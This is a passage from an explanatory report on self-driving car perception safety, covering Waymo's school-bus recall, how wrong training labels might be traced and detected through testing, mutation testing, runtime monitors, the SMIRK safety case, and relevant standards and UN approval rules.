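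In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, officials in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases in which robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, illegally passed a stopped bus. In one case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

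Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the affected software ran from the 20 August release to the one before 5 November. Waymo had updated every vehicle by 17 November. Waymo said a software issue contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

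The cars probably detected the buses, because a car that slows for a bus has usually detected at least a large vehicle, if not its lights. The planner may then have treated the bus as an ordinary stationary vehicle that it could drive around, which would be a planning fault. Alternatively, perception could have detected the flashing lights or stop arm at first and lost them while the car was waiting. This missed detection would look the same as a planning fault from outside the car.

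To tell a perception failure from a planning failure, investigators would need the car's internal record from the moment it moved off. If the software still detected red lights and a stop arm, the fault lay in planning. If it no longer detected them, perception had failed, although a well-designed planner might still have waited for more evidence that the lights were off.

The violations continued after the update. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask about a software fix and whether the company would stop driving while Austin's students were travelling to and from school, as the school district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

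Nearly a year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA saying "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the remedy. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those incidents. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query was open as of 9 November. NTSB had begun a separate investigation earlier in the year.

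Incidents after 17 November show that the update did not completely solve the problem, but it may still have had some effect. The update was completed 89 days after the first affected release, and the query opened 354 days after that. If NHTSA compared those two periods, most incidents could have happened after the update even if the daily rate had fallen by almost three-quarters. School holidays and changes in fleet size would alter this estimate. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

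The recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...*. NHTSA is separately handling a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The collision alone does not establish whether the car misclassified the child, detected the child late or had too little room to stop.

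### Tracing a crash to a wrong label

The NTSB did not trace the Tempe crash to label noise, and Zoox gave no cause for its smoke defect. These records do not rule out that another public investigation has linked a crash or defect to label noise. But even thorough investigators would find that link difficult to establish, because they would need much more than a record of what the car did.

The NTSB had unusually good data on the Tempe crash. Uber supplied the times, classes, predicted paths and speeds, and replayed the sensor data for investigators. From this, investigators could determine that the software had misclassified the woman and how the error affected braking. To determine why the network had learned to classify her that way, they would also have needed the labeled images and lidar scans used to train the exact version in the car.

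Finding wrong labels in that data would not be enough, because most wrong labels have no noticeable effect on a given decision. Engineers would have to find training examples that resembled the woman and her bicycle, correct their labels and retrain the network. They would then run both the original and the corrected network on the sensor data from the crash.

Because results vary between training runs, engineers would have to compare several networks trained on the original labels with several trained on the corrected ones. With ten networks in each group, wrong labels would be a likely cause if nine in the first group kept changing the woman's class and only one in the second did, but not if the counts were six and five. The engineers would also have to run the old prediction and braking software on each network's output, because a better classification might not have prevented the crash.

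Companies seldom have a reason to find out which change fixed a defect when they issue a recall. A developer can add new examples, correct old labels, retrain the network and change the planner in a single update. If the car then passes the test it failed before, the company can release the update without knowing which change solved the problem. The recall form has fields for a description of the defect, its cause and the remedy, but no separate section for training data, so a company might complete the cause field by describing only the software's behaviour.

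The company also controls most of the evidence. In the Tempe investigation, NTSB's group on vehicle automation included an Uber manager and a Volvo adviser alongside the agency's investigator. That gave NTSB access to people who understood the systems. NTSB also checked some of Uber's data against the Volvo's own recordings, but those covered the car's movement, not how Uber's network classified objects.

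Public records are a poor guide to how often misclassification occurs, because they mostly cover crashes, traffic violations and events that a company has to report. If a car classifies a pedestrian as a pole and she waits at the kerb, there may be nothing to report. Counting recalls by cause would not correct for this, because a company that examines its data carefully may find and report more defects than a less careful one.

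Crashes could become harder to reconstruct with end-to-end systems. The NTSB could trace the errors in the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded a class and a predicted path for the woman at each step. An end-to-end network may leave no such record, so investigators who replayed the sensor data might learn only that the car did not slow down.

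## Tests and checks before release

Investigators can seldom trace a crash to wrong labels, so a developer's best chance of finding them is before release. For example, if a file-conversion program deletes 10,000 of the 50,000 cyclist labels in the training data but leaves the images, the detector learns to treat the unlabelled cyclists as background. Each kind of check can find some faults but not others.

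The harm depends on which labels disappear. If the program deletes labels at random, an ideal detector's scores for cyclists all fall by a fifth. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the software discards every cyclist who would have scored below 0.625 with complete labels. If the program fails only on night recordings, it deletes 80% of their 12,500 labels. An ideal detector then gives no cyclist at night a score above 0.2, and the software discards them all. A real network would probably do somewhat better, because it can apply some of what it learned from daytime images.

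| Check | Reveals labels lost at random? | Reveals night labels lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting labels before and after processing | Yes | Yes |
| Relabelling a random sample of images | Yes, with enough cyclists | Yes, with enough cyclists |
| Independent test set, average score over all classes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Independent test set, misses by class and lighting | Probably | Yes |
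| Replay, compared with the previous release | Probably, if that release was sound | Yes, if that release was sound and the drives include night |
| Error injection | No | No |
| Track tests | Probably not | Only at night |
| Limited release under supervision | Perhaps, slowly | Only at night |

### Counting and sampling labels

The easiest check is to count the labels. Provenance records list where each label came from and which programs have changed it. If the labelling firm delivered 50,000 cyclist boxes and the training program loaded 40,000, something has gone wrong, whichever boxes are missing. But counting can't detect cyclists that annotators never labelled. If they had overlooked the same 10,000 cyclists, both totals would be 40,000.

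To find cyclists that nobody labelled, people have to search a random sample of the images again. Checking a sample of the labels would not reveal them, since the 40,000 that remain are correct. If the searchers find 14 cyclists, there is a 96% chance that at least one has no label. One missing label proves little, though, because annotators overlook some road users in any large dataset. The developer needs to know what share of cyclists have no label, and with 400 cyclists the estimate would be 20%, give or take 4 percentage points. If 100 of the 400 were riding at night and all the missing labels were among them, it would also be clear that the missing labels are concentrated at night.

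Cyclists are rare in many recordings. If one image in 50 shows a cyclist, finding 400 such images means checking about 20,000. Software that flags suspicious labels can shorten the search, but it tends to miss the same objects that detectors miss.

### Test sets and averages

A test set that went through the same conversion program is also missing a fifth of its cyclist labels. The remaining labels are still correct, so the developer can use them to measure how many of those cyclists the detector misses. But, as with KITTI's overlooked pedestrians, the test favours a detector that has learned the same gaps. If the program had deleted every cargo bike label, the developer couldn't use the test labels to measure how many cargo bikes the detector misses.

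Independent labels avoid this problem if different people drew them and different software processed them. Average precision may still not reveal that labels were lost at random, because the loss does not change the ideal ranking of reports. The developer therefore has to count misses at the threshold the car will use. It would also help to compare the scores for clearly visible cyclists with those from the previous release, since a general drop from 0.95 to 0.76 is easy to see.

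The night version does change the ranking, but an average over classes can still hide the change. If average precision for cyclists falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and nine other classes stay the same, the mean falls by only 0.015. Two training runs on identical data might differ by that much. Separate results for cyclists at night would show the fault.

Splitting the results into many groups produces false alarms and leaves some groups with too few examples to test. Ten classes, four distance ranges and three kinds of lighting make 120 groups. If the developer investigates every group whose score falls by an amount that chance would produce 5% of the time, about six groups will be false alarms with each release. A second test on new recordings can separate most of the false alarms from real faults.

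### From recorded drives to the road

In a replay test, the developer runs the new software on sensor data from earlier drives and compares its reports with those of the previous release. The drives don't need to be labeled first. If the old software reported 1,000 cyclists at night and the new software reports 300, an engineer can look into the difference. Replay won't reveal that the conversion program has been deleting labels for years, because both releases then have the same fault. It also cannot show exactly how a drive would have ended with the new software, since a car that braked later would have recorded different images.

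Error injection can show what happens if the car misses a cyclist, but it would not reveal the lost labels, because the testers choose the errors themselves. It can also expose gaps in the simulated scenarios. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes altering the messages from perception to the planner, for example by hiding an obstacle between the second and third seconds of a drive. The scenarios are good enough for that fault if the alteration makes the car break a safety rule in at least one of them. If the car brakes or steers differently but stays safe in every scenario, the developer needs a harder one.

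Shin suggests treating the fault as harmless if it never changes the car's controls. This is risky because a fault that hides cyclists would also change nothing in scenarios without cyclists, so the developer should first confirm that the hidden object was in or near the car's path. Shin has not yet tested the proposal in experiments, and notes that simulators can behave differently from run to run, which makes small differences in control hard to interpret.

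Track tests use real sensors and brakes, with a dummy cyclist on a closed road. They are slow, which limits how often a developer can repeat each one. A car that misses the dummy in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a miss. A dummy in plain view is also easy to detect. Even after random label loss, an ideal detector would give it a score of about 0.8, and the car would pass. A single run at night might reveal the other version of the fault.

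In a limited release, a few cars drive on public roads with a trained supervisor ready to take over. The cars meet real cyclists, including ones that nobody thought to simulate, and they have to drive at night as well as during the day. If the supervisor brakes first, engineers have to reconstruct whether the car would have braked. The supervisor may also not notice when the software misses a cyclist in the next lane, so the developer has to search the recordings for misses as well as count takeovers. The Tempe crash showed that supervision can fail when the supervisor stops watching.

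### Corrupting labels to test the test suite

A developer can check whether a test suite would catch lost labels by deliberately deleting some labels and running the tests. Programmers have long used this method, called mutation testing, on ordinary software. They make a small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and run the tests on the altered version, or mutant. If the test results change, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If the results stay the same, the tests would probably miss a similar real bug.

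*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks. Some of its mutants are networks trained on altered data, such as data with wrong labels or missing examples, either throughout the dataset or in one class only. Others are made by altering the trained network itself, which is faster because it requires no new training.

A test set kills a class in a mutant if the mutant misclassifies at least one image of that class that the original network classified correctly. With 20 mutants and ten classes, there are 200 possible kills, so a test set that makes 150 of them has a mutation score of 75%. Ma and colleagues altered 1% of the training data for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Test sets with all classes equally represented always scored higher than sets drawn mostly from one class. This is a reasonable first check of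 the method, but it does not show that test sets with higher scores are more likely to find real faults.

Counting individual changes can also mislead, because results vary between training runs and one new mistake may have nothing to do with the corrupted labels. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) therefore trained each original network and each mutant 20 times. They counted a mutant as killed only if the two groups' results differed significantly and by at least half a standard deviation.

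DeepCrime also searches for the smallest amount of damage that a test set can detect. It starts with the most extreme setting and keeps halving the range. In an example from the paper, the training data reveal any deletion of more than 5% of examples, while the test set reveals only deletions of more than 25%. With 99% as the largest deletion, the score is

(0.99 − 0.25)/(0.99 − 0.05) ≈ 0.79.

For the faulty cyclist release, the smallest loss the test set can detect matters more than the score. A test set that detects only losses above 25% would miss a 20% loss, even with a score of 0.79.

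To test whether the score falls when a test set gets worse, Humbatova and colleagues removed many of the most informative examples from test sets and compared the scores with those of the full sets. They also tried DeepMutation++, a later version of DeepMutation that alters networks that have already been trained. The two tools calculate their scores differently, so only the change in each tool's score can be compared.

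| Network's task | DeepCrime, weak set | DeepCrime, full set | DeepMutation++, weak set | DeepMutation++, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simulated car | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Recognising digits | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Recognising speakers | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Estimating where an eye is looking | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The weak steering set had 1,000 images but detected none of the damage that the tool counted. The hardest steering mutant to detect had wrong labels for 18.75% of one class, and any single image was very unlikely to distinguish it from the original. Those labels were steering angles, so the result does not transfer directly to missing cyclists, but it shows that damage on this scale can be hard to detect.

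To apply the method to a car's detector, the developer would have to add a change that deletes a box while leaving the image in place, because none of DeepCrime's 24 kinds of change does this. The developer would also need a way to compare lists of objects. *UAMTERS* (2026) counts a "miss" when the original detector reports an object and the mutant has no sufficiently overlapping box of the same class, and a "ghost" when only the mutant reports an object. A cyclist that the mutant classifies as a pedestrian therefore counts as one of each. If the suite fails to kill a mutant, the developer can add harder tests, and *DeepMetis* (2021) describes a tool that generates new inputs for this purpose.

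Cost is a serious obstacle. Humbatova and colleagues needed 13,400 training runs for five fairly small systems. A developer worried about a few specific faults could do far fewer, perhaps training 20 detectors on complete labels and 20 on labels that omit a fifth of the cyclists, but even 40 runs of a large detector are expensive.

Altering networks after training would take less computation, but the resulting faults seem less realistic. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared mutants, which are networks with deliberately introduced faults, with 86 real bugs. It measured how often a test input that exposed a mutant also exposed the real bug. Mutants made before training did best or tied for best on 56 of the bugs, and a separate statistical test also favoured them.

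Even these mutants were an imperfect substitute. The typical figure for the best types was about 0.6, and it was lower for the 19 data bugs than for program bugs. Killing a mutant with missing cyclist labels is therefore good evidence that the suite can detect that loss, but weaker evidence that it can detect other labelling faults.

### Weighting errors by the braking they require

Average precision treats a missed cyclist 10 metres ahead the same as one 50 metres ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, propose scoring a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment while the detector was missing it. For an object ahead that keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

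a = Δv²/(2(R − Δv·t)),

where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing on the object, R the distance and t the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. They count a miss as critical at 4 metres per second squared or more, and cap the value at 10.

Two hypothetical detectors are tested on 1,000 images, each showing one cyclist. The car travels at 15 metres per second, and the cyclist travels at 5 in the same lane and direction. Neither detector makes false reports, so average precision equals the share of cyclists found.

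| Detector | Missed cyclists | Average precision | Hardest braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 50 metres | 0.90 | 1.1 m/s² |
| B | 40 at 50 metres, 20 at 10 metres | 0.94 | 7.1 m/s² |

Detector B has higher average precision, but 20 of its misses would require emergency braking. Detector A's misses would require only gentle braking if it found the cyclists a moment later.

Kaul and colleagues score each false detection by multiplying the average braking it would require by its duration. One that lasted 12 seconds and required braking at 1.46 metres per second squared scored 17.5 metres per second of lost speed. Another required much harder braking, at 6.4 metres per second squared, but scored only 9.5 metres per second because it lasted 1.5 seconds.

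The name is slightly misleading, because some phantoms scored as much as 200 metres per second, far more speed than any car could lose. The recorded car never brakes for the phantom, so the formula can count the same braking demand again in every frame. The result is better understood as a measure of nuisance than as a prediction of the car's speed.

The team compared three perception systems on cars in the nuScenes dataset:

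| System | Cars found | Critical misses | Total speed lost to phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 70% | 696 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 67% | 764 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 60% | 919 | 4,723 m/s |

BEVFusion would brake needlessly far less often than the other two systems, and 86% of its reports were right, but it had the most critical misses. A developer who looked only at false alarms would choose it. The ranking might change at a different confidence threshold, however, because the team used a threshold of 0.1 for all three systems, whose scores are not on the same scale.

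The number of critical misses is also much higher than the number of dangerous events. The method first checks whether a collision is physically possible, but it ignores lanes and road edges. About 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the recording car's path, many of them more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find cases to examine, and say the scores are unsuitable for safety certification.

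The study scored detection of only cars and trucks, so it has no results for cyclists. The method also relies on correct test labels. If a detector finds a cyclist missing from the labels, the test counts the detection as a phantom and may deduct points for the braking it causes.

### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the new release meets 3,000 cyclists in testing and detects every one in time. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

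p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If the system has no misses in 3,000 test encounters, the developer can claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of encounters. With one miss in 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take 3 million encounters without a miss.

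A miss rate of 0.1% may be too high. For a fleet that meets 10,000 cyclists a day, that rate would mean up to ten misses a day, though most might be harmless. The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 150 of the 3,000 encounters were at night, the limit for night riding is 2%. If none were at night, the test provides no evidence about night riding, and the release with the missing night labels could pass.

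Repeated frames weaken the claim further. A camera recording ten frames per second takes 50 images of a cyclist in five seconds, so 3,000 images might show only 60 people. If the detector finds each person in either every frame or none, the developer has 60 independent results and the limit is 4.9%. Results from real frames are usually partly correlated. Survey statisticians adjust for correlation within groups by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With m = 50 and r = 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 118 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 2.5%.

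Errors in the test labels can matter even more. Suppose the 3,000 labelled cyclists are only 80% of the cyclists in the recordings, and the detector finds all of them but misses 75 of the 750 unlabelled ones. The test would record no misses, but the true miss rate would be 75 in 3,750, or 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% limit the developer would claim.

Testing on more encounters would not make up for cyclists missing from the labels. If annotators omitted 0.5% of cyclists and nobody knows whether the detector found them, the developer must assume it may have missed them all. The upper limit on the miss rate then cannot fall below 0.5%, however many labelled cyclists the detector finds. Even the careful relabelling of KITTI's pedestrians left out about 0.5% of them.

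Test sets contain some labels for objects that are not there, so a good detector can appear to miss something. Engineers have to review these apparent misses, but they may too readily excuse a real miss as a labelling error. Having them judge the image without knowing what the detector reported reduces this risk.

Repeated attempts also make the test easier to pass by luck. A release with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-encounter test. If a developer tests 20 such releases and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Retraining on failed encounters and then testing on them again is even worse, because the network may have learned those particular cases. The final test needs encounters that nobody has used to improve the detector.

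### Runtime monitors

Since no practical test can rule out every miss, developers can add software that checks for perception errors while the car is driving. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) describe a two-part monitor. One part divides the area around the car into a grid, uses lidar points to mark which cells are occupied, and compares the grid with perception's list of objects. An occupied cell with no listed object suggests a missed detection, while a listed object with no occupied cell suggests a false detection.

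One check is whether each object's movement is physically possible. If a cyclist's speed jumps from 5 to 15 metres per second in a tenth of a second, at least one of the measurements is probably wrong.

The grid could help in the cyclist example because it doesn't use classes or a trained detector. Even if the network treats the cyclist as background, her lidar points remain. The movement check would not help because it only examines objects on the list.

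Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor by adding errors to correct lists of objects, mostly in simulation. With half-metre cells, the grid detected over 90% of constant errors that made pedestrians appear more than 0.7 metres too far away. In busier scenes, its detection rate levelled off at about 90%, since lidar cannot record an object hidden behind another. The movement check found sudden errors but not constant ones, because an object that is always one metre out of place still moves normally. These experiments did not test missed objects, which the team had studied earlier.

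False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the percentages. The movement check raised false alarms in fewer than 0.5% of cases, which the team calls negligible. If that is the rate for each object in each frame, a car tracking 30 objects at ten frames per second could have up to 1.5 false alarms per second. The planner would have to ignore brief alarms or respond gently, and either choice would delay its response to a real error.

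Before release, engineers can also run a monitor on recorded, unlabelled drives to count how often lidar finds something solid that the new detector does not report. If the count is much higher than for the previous release, they have a reason to look for missing labels.

### Emergency braking and shared faults

Unlike a monitor, a separate emergency braking system can stop the car without the main planner. It helps most if it fails in different situations from the main system. If the main system misses 2% of cyclists, the backup misses 10%, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same cyclist 0.2% of the time.

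Suppose the backup has its own neural network, but the developer trained it on the same labels as the main system's, so both networks have learned to treat many cyclists at night as background. If the main system misses 2% of cyclists and the backup misses 80% of those, both miss 1.6%, eight times the 0.2% that the developer calculated. A third network trained on the same data might hardly lower that figure.

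Systems that use different sensors can still fail together if their networks learn from the same incomplete set of labeled boxes. Systems with separate training data can also fail together if engineers chose their thresholds using the same faulty test set, or if smoke blocks both sensors. A backup that works directly from lidar points does not depend on the labels, but smoke can still block it, and it may discard the few points from a distant cyclist as noise.

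Buerkle and colleagues question whether developers can build systems that are both different enough and equally good. They note that the weakest system often determines how the whole car behaves. If either system alone can make the car brake, the car brakes for the false alarms of both, but if both have to agree, a miss by either one prevents braking.

Developers can measure how often a main perception system and its backup fail together by running both on the same recordings. If the main system misses 200 of 10,000 cyclists and the backup misses 1,000, they should have about 20 missed cyclists in common if their errors are independent. If they have 160 in common, engineers should look for a shared cause. The labels have to come from a source that neither system has used, because a cyclist missing from the labels would not be counted as a miss for either system.

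## Safety cases, standards and approval rules

After extensive testing, a developer still has to show that the results are evidence of a safe car. Many developers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that the car rarely causes collisions, and its lowest claims might be about a detector's score on a set of test images.

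Connecting a self-driving car's perception accuracy to its crash rate is difficult. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) discusses an earlier template whose examples included a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a detector that recognises traffic lights in 87% of images. The template included no explanation of how missed traffic lights would affect the crash rate.

### From a crash rate to missed frames

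Salay and colleagues start with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors. They divide it, like a budget, among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would lead to a crash in that situation. For example, a car may be waiting to turn left while its detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames. The limit for each pattern is

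E × M × C,

where E is how often the situation occurs, M is the probability that perception makes those errors in it, and C is the probability that a crash follows.

Each factor needs its own evidence. Traffic data can supply E, simulations with injected errors can supply C, and tests on recorded frames can supply M. The budget also needs an allowance for crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this allowance on a US list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which would leave 0.6% uncovered. This assumes that self-driving cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

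In one worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. It begins to brake gently 34.7 metres away and has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second at 19.65 metres. If it then loses track of the stopped car and accelerates at 3.02 metres per second squared for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left. An emergency stop from that speed takes 15.4 metres, so a longer interruption would cause a crash.

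At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker also keeps an object through nine consecutive missed frames before losing it, so the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the car with probability p in each frame, independently, then

M = Σ (55 choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 14 to 55.

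Salay and colleagues measured p for the lidar detector PointPillars on KITTI, but used the upper limit of a 99% confidence interval instead of the measured rate.

| Scene | Test frames | Frames missed | Upper limit for p | Upper limit for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

The limit for M is about 1 in 10,000 approaches when weighted by how common crowded scenes are. Salay and colleagues assume that there is a stopped car at every junction, that junctions are 500 metres apart and that 14 misses always cause a crash. These pessimistic assumptions give an upper limit of 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames, or one every 126 hours.

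Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the limit, even though the detector missed a smaller share of frames in them. This is because the sample of crowded scenes was small and contained only three misses. With ten times as many frames and the same miss rate, the upper limit for p would fall to 6.6% and the limit for M to about 1 in 100,000. More test data would therefore help most in crowded scenes.

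### The permitted miss rate

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is invalid for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably keep missing it. If the 5.2% miss rate in ordinary scenes came entirely from cars that the detector never recognised, about one approach in 19 would have at least 14 misses, rather than one in 87,000.

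The same problem arises when a developer derives a permitted miss rate from a crash limit. Suppose the limit is one crash into a stopped car per million hours. At 40 km/h, with a junction every 500 metres, the car makes 80 approaches an hour, so M can be at most 1 in 80 million. The detector can then miss the stopped car in 3.8% of frames if misses are independent, but if they are permanent, it can fail to recognise only one stopped car in 80 million.

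As well as limiting missed frames, the safety case has to limit how long misses last, especially since errors learned from wrong labels tend to persist.

### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the pedestrian recognition software in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They designed SMIRK for very easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

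When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then compares the detected object with the training data and rejects it if it looks too different. This should stop the car from braking for a traffic cone, for example. If the object also passes a final plausibility check, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

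The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. It divided its data requirements into four groups:

- Relevant: the images match SMIRK's camera and driving conditions.
- Complete: they include pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, seen from all angles, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, and sometimes partly out of view.
- Balanced: they represent men, women and children fairly.
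- Accurate: every pedestrian has a correct label, and each box contains the whole person and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

The simulator records which pixels belong to a pedestrian, and a script turns them into bounding boxes, so the team treated the labels as accurate. It also checked a sample by hand. The team generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Engineers who had not helped develop the network did the final verification, using human figures that were not in the training data.

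| Requirement | Limit in the test | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met all four limits with the safety cage. But the last limit differs from the written requirement, which allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences. SMIRK would have failed that requirement. Borg and colleagues do not explain why the two differ.

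The averages also obscure a problem with the safety cage, which reduced false detections but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were of one figure, a male construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers, which may be why the cage rejected him.

The paper does not report the miss rate for this pedestrian at close range. If he appeared in a third of the close images, as the dataset's design suggests, the cage made SMIRK miss him in about 8% of them, which is above the 7% limit that the average met. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, so a single error could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

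The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, selected from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions. SMIRK began to brake in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. The two collisions still counted as passes because the requirement was to brake when a collision was imminent, not to prevent every collision.

In one of these passes, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. This is puzzling because, at their combined speed, the car had about a second to brake and should have slowed much more.

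### Where wrong labels could pass

SMIRK's limit on false detections is a good check for labels missing at random from the test data, because each unlabelled pedestrian that the network finds counts as a false detection. If 1% of the verification labels within 80 metres had been missing at random, the network would probably have produced about 1,500 false detections, but the test recorded 23 with the safety cage.

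This check would not reveal a systematic error, because the same script produced the boxes for training and testing. If the script had failed to label pedestrians walking away from the car, the network could have learned to ignore them, and the test would have counted neither a miss nor a false detection. The team's automatic data checks might not have caught the problem, because they covered the positions, sizes and shapes of boxes, not the direction in which people walked.

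The driving tests would probably have exposed this error, because they included pedestrians walking away and the simulator can register a collision without using the labels. The tests might not have exposed a gap affecting a rarer kind of pedestrian.

A label can also meet the requirements and still mislead. In one published image, a single pixel of a mostly hidden pedestrian greatly enlarges the labelled box. The network detected the visible arm, but the box it drew was so much smaller than the labelled one that the test counted it as a false detection.

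Developers of real cars cannot realistically require every label to be correct, given the error rates that auditors have found in KITTI. A more useful requirement would limit the error rate for each class and condition and specify how many images people must recheck to show that the labels are within that limit. Borg and colleagues expect data management to be one of the two parts of their safety case that would change most for a real vehicle.

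### What the standards require

Four documents are particularly relevant to errors in perception:

| Document | Subject | Relevance to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faulty electronics and software | Developers must assess software tools whose errors could affect the car |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a system without a fault | Developers must show that the remaining risk from weak perception is acceptable |
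| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Covers the preparation, checking and maintenance of datasets |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | The safety case has to address training and test data |

ISO 26262 covers a broken camera, while ISO 21448 covers a working camera whose detector fails to recognise wheelchair users. The boundary is less clear if a program accidentally deletes training labels, because the program has a fault but a car running the resulting detector may have no faulty part.

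ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning well, because engineers do not write a neural network's behaviour line by line. *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi, 2024) reviews proposals to adapt established methods. One would apply the standard's software-development process to machine learning and have experts justify design choices that the requirements leave open. Another would develop a dataset in the same stages as other car components, from requirements to verification, but it does not cover the choice of model.

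ISO 21448 requires developers to consider both known hazards and those they have not yet discovered. Abrecht and colleagues note that clause 11 requires evidence that the risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and that clause 13 requires monitoring after release. They also list poor labelling among 14 safety concerns that developers should address. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so poisoned training data falls under cybersecurity standards.

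ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals more directly with datasets. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard exists. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case should cover and calls for an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a particular test or passing score.

None of the four sets a maximum share of wrong labels. The developer has to choose a limit and defend it.

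### Approval in different countries

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, use credible tests and monitor their cars after release, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that manufacturers must provide "structured evidence" that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, which is essentially the purpose of a safety case.

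The legal effect of the UN's rules for self-driving cars depends on the country. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the UN added identical rules to two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise one another's approvals, so a weak assessment in one could affect all of them. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, does not provide for this recognition.

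Reports also differ on when the rules take effect. The secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, while WAM reported that they would do so in about a month. The January date fits the 1958 agreement's usual six-month period for objections. On that timetable, no manufacturer could have an approval under that agreement's version of the rules in December 2026.

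Since 2022, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed national authorities to approve fully automated driving systems. An authority, usually with help from a technical service, audits the manufacturer's safety management, assesses its evidence and has the vehicle tested. As originally adopted, the scheme covered small series of up to 1,500 cars of each type per year.

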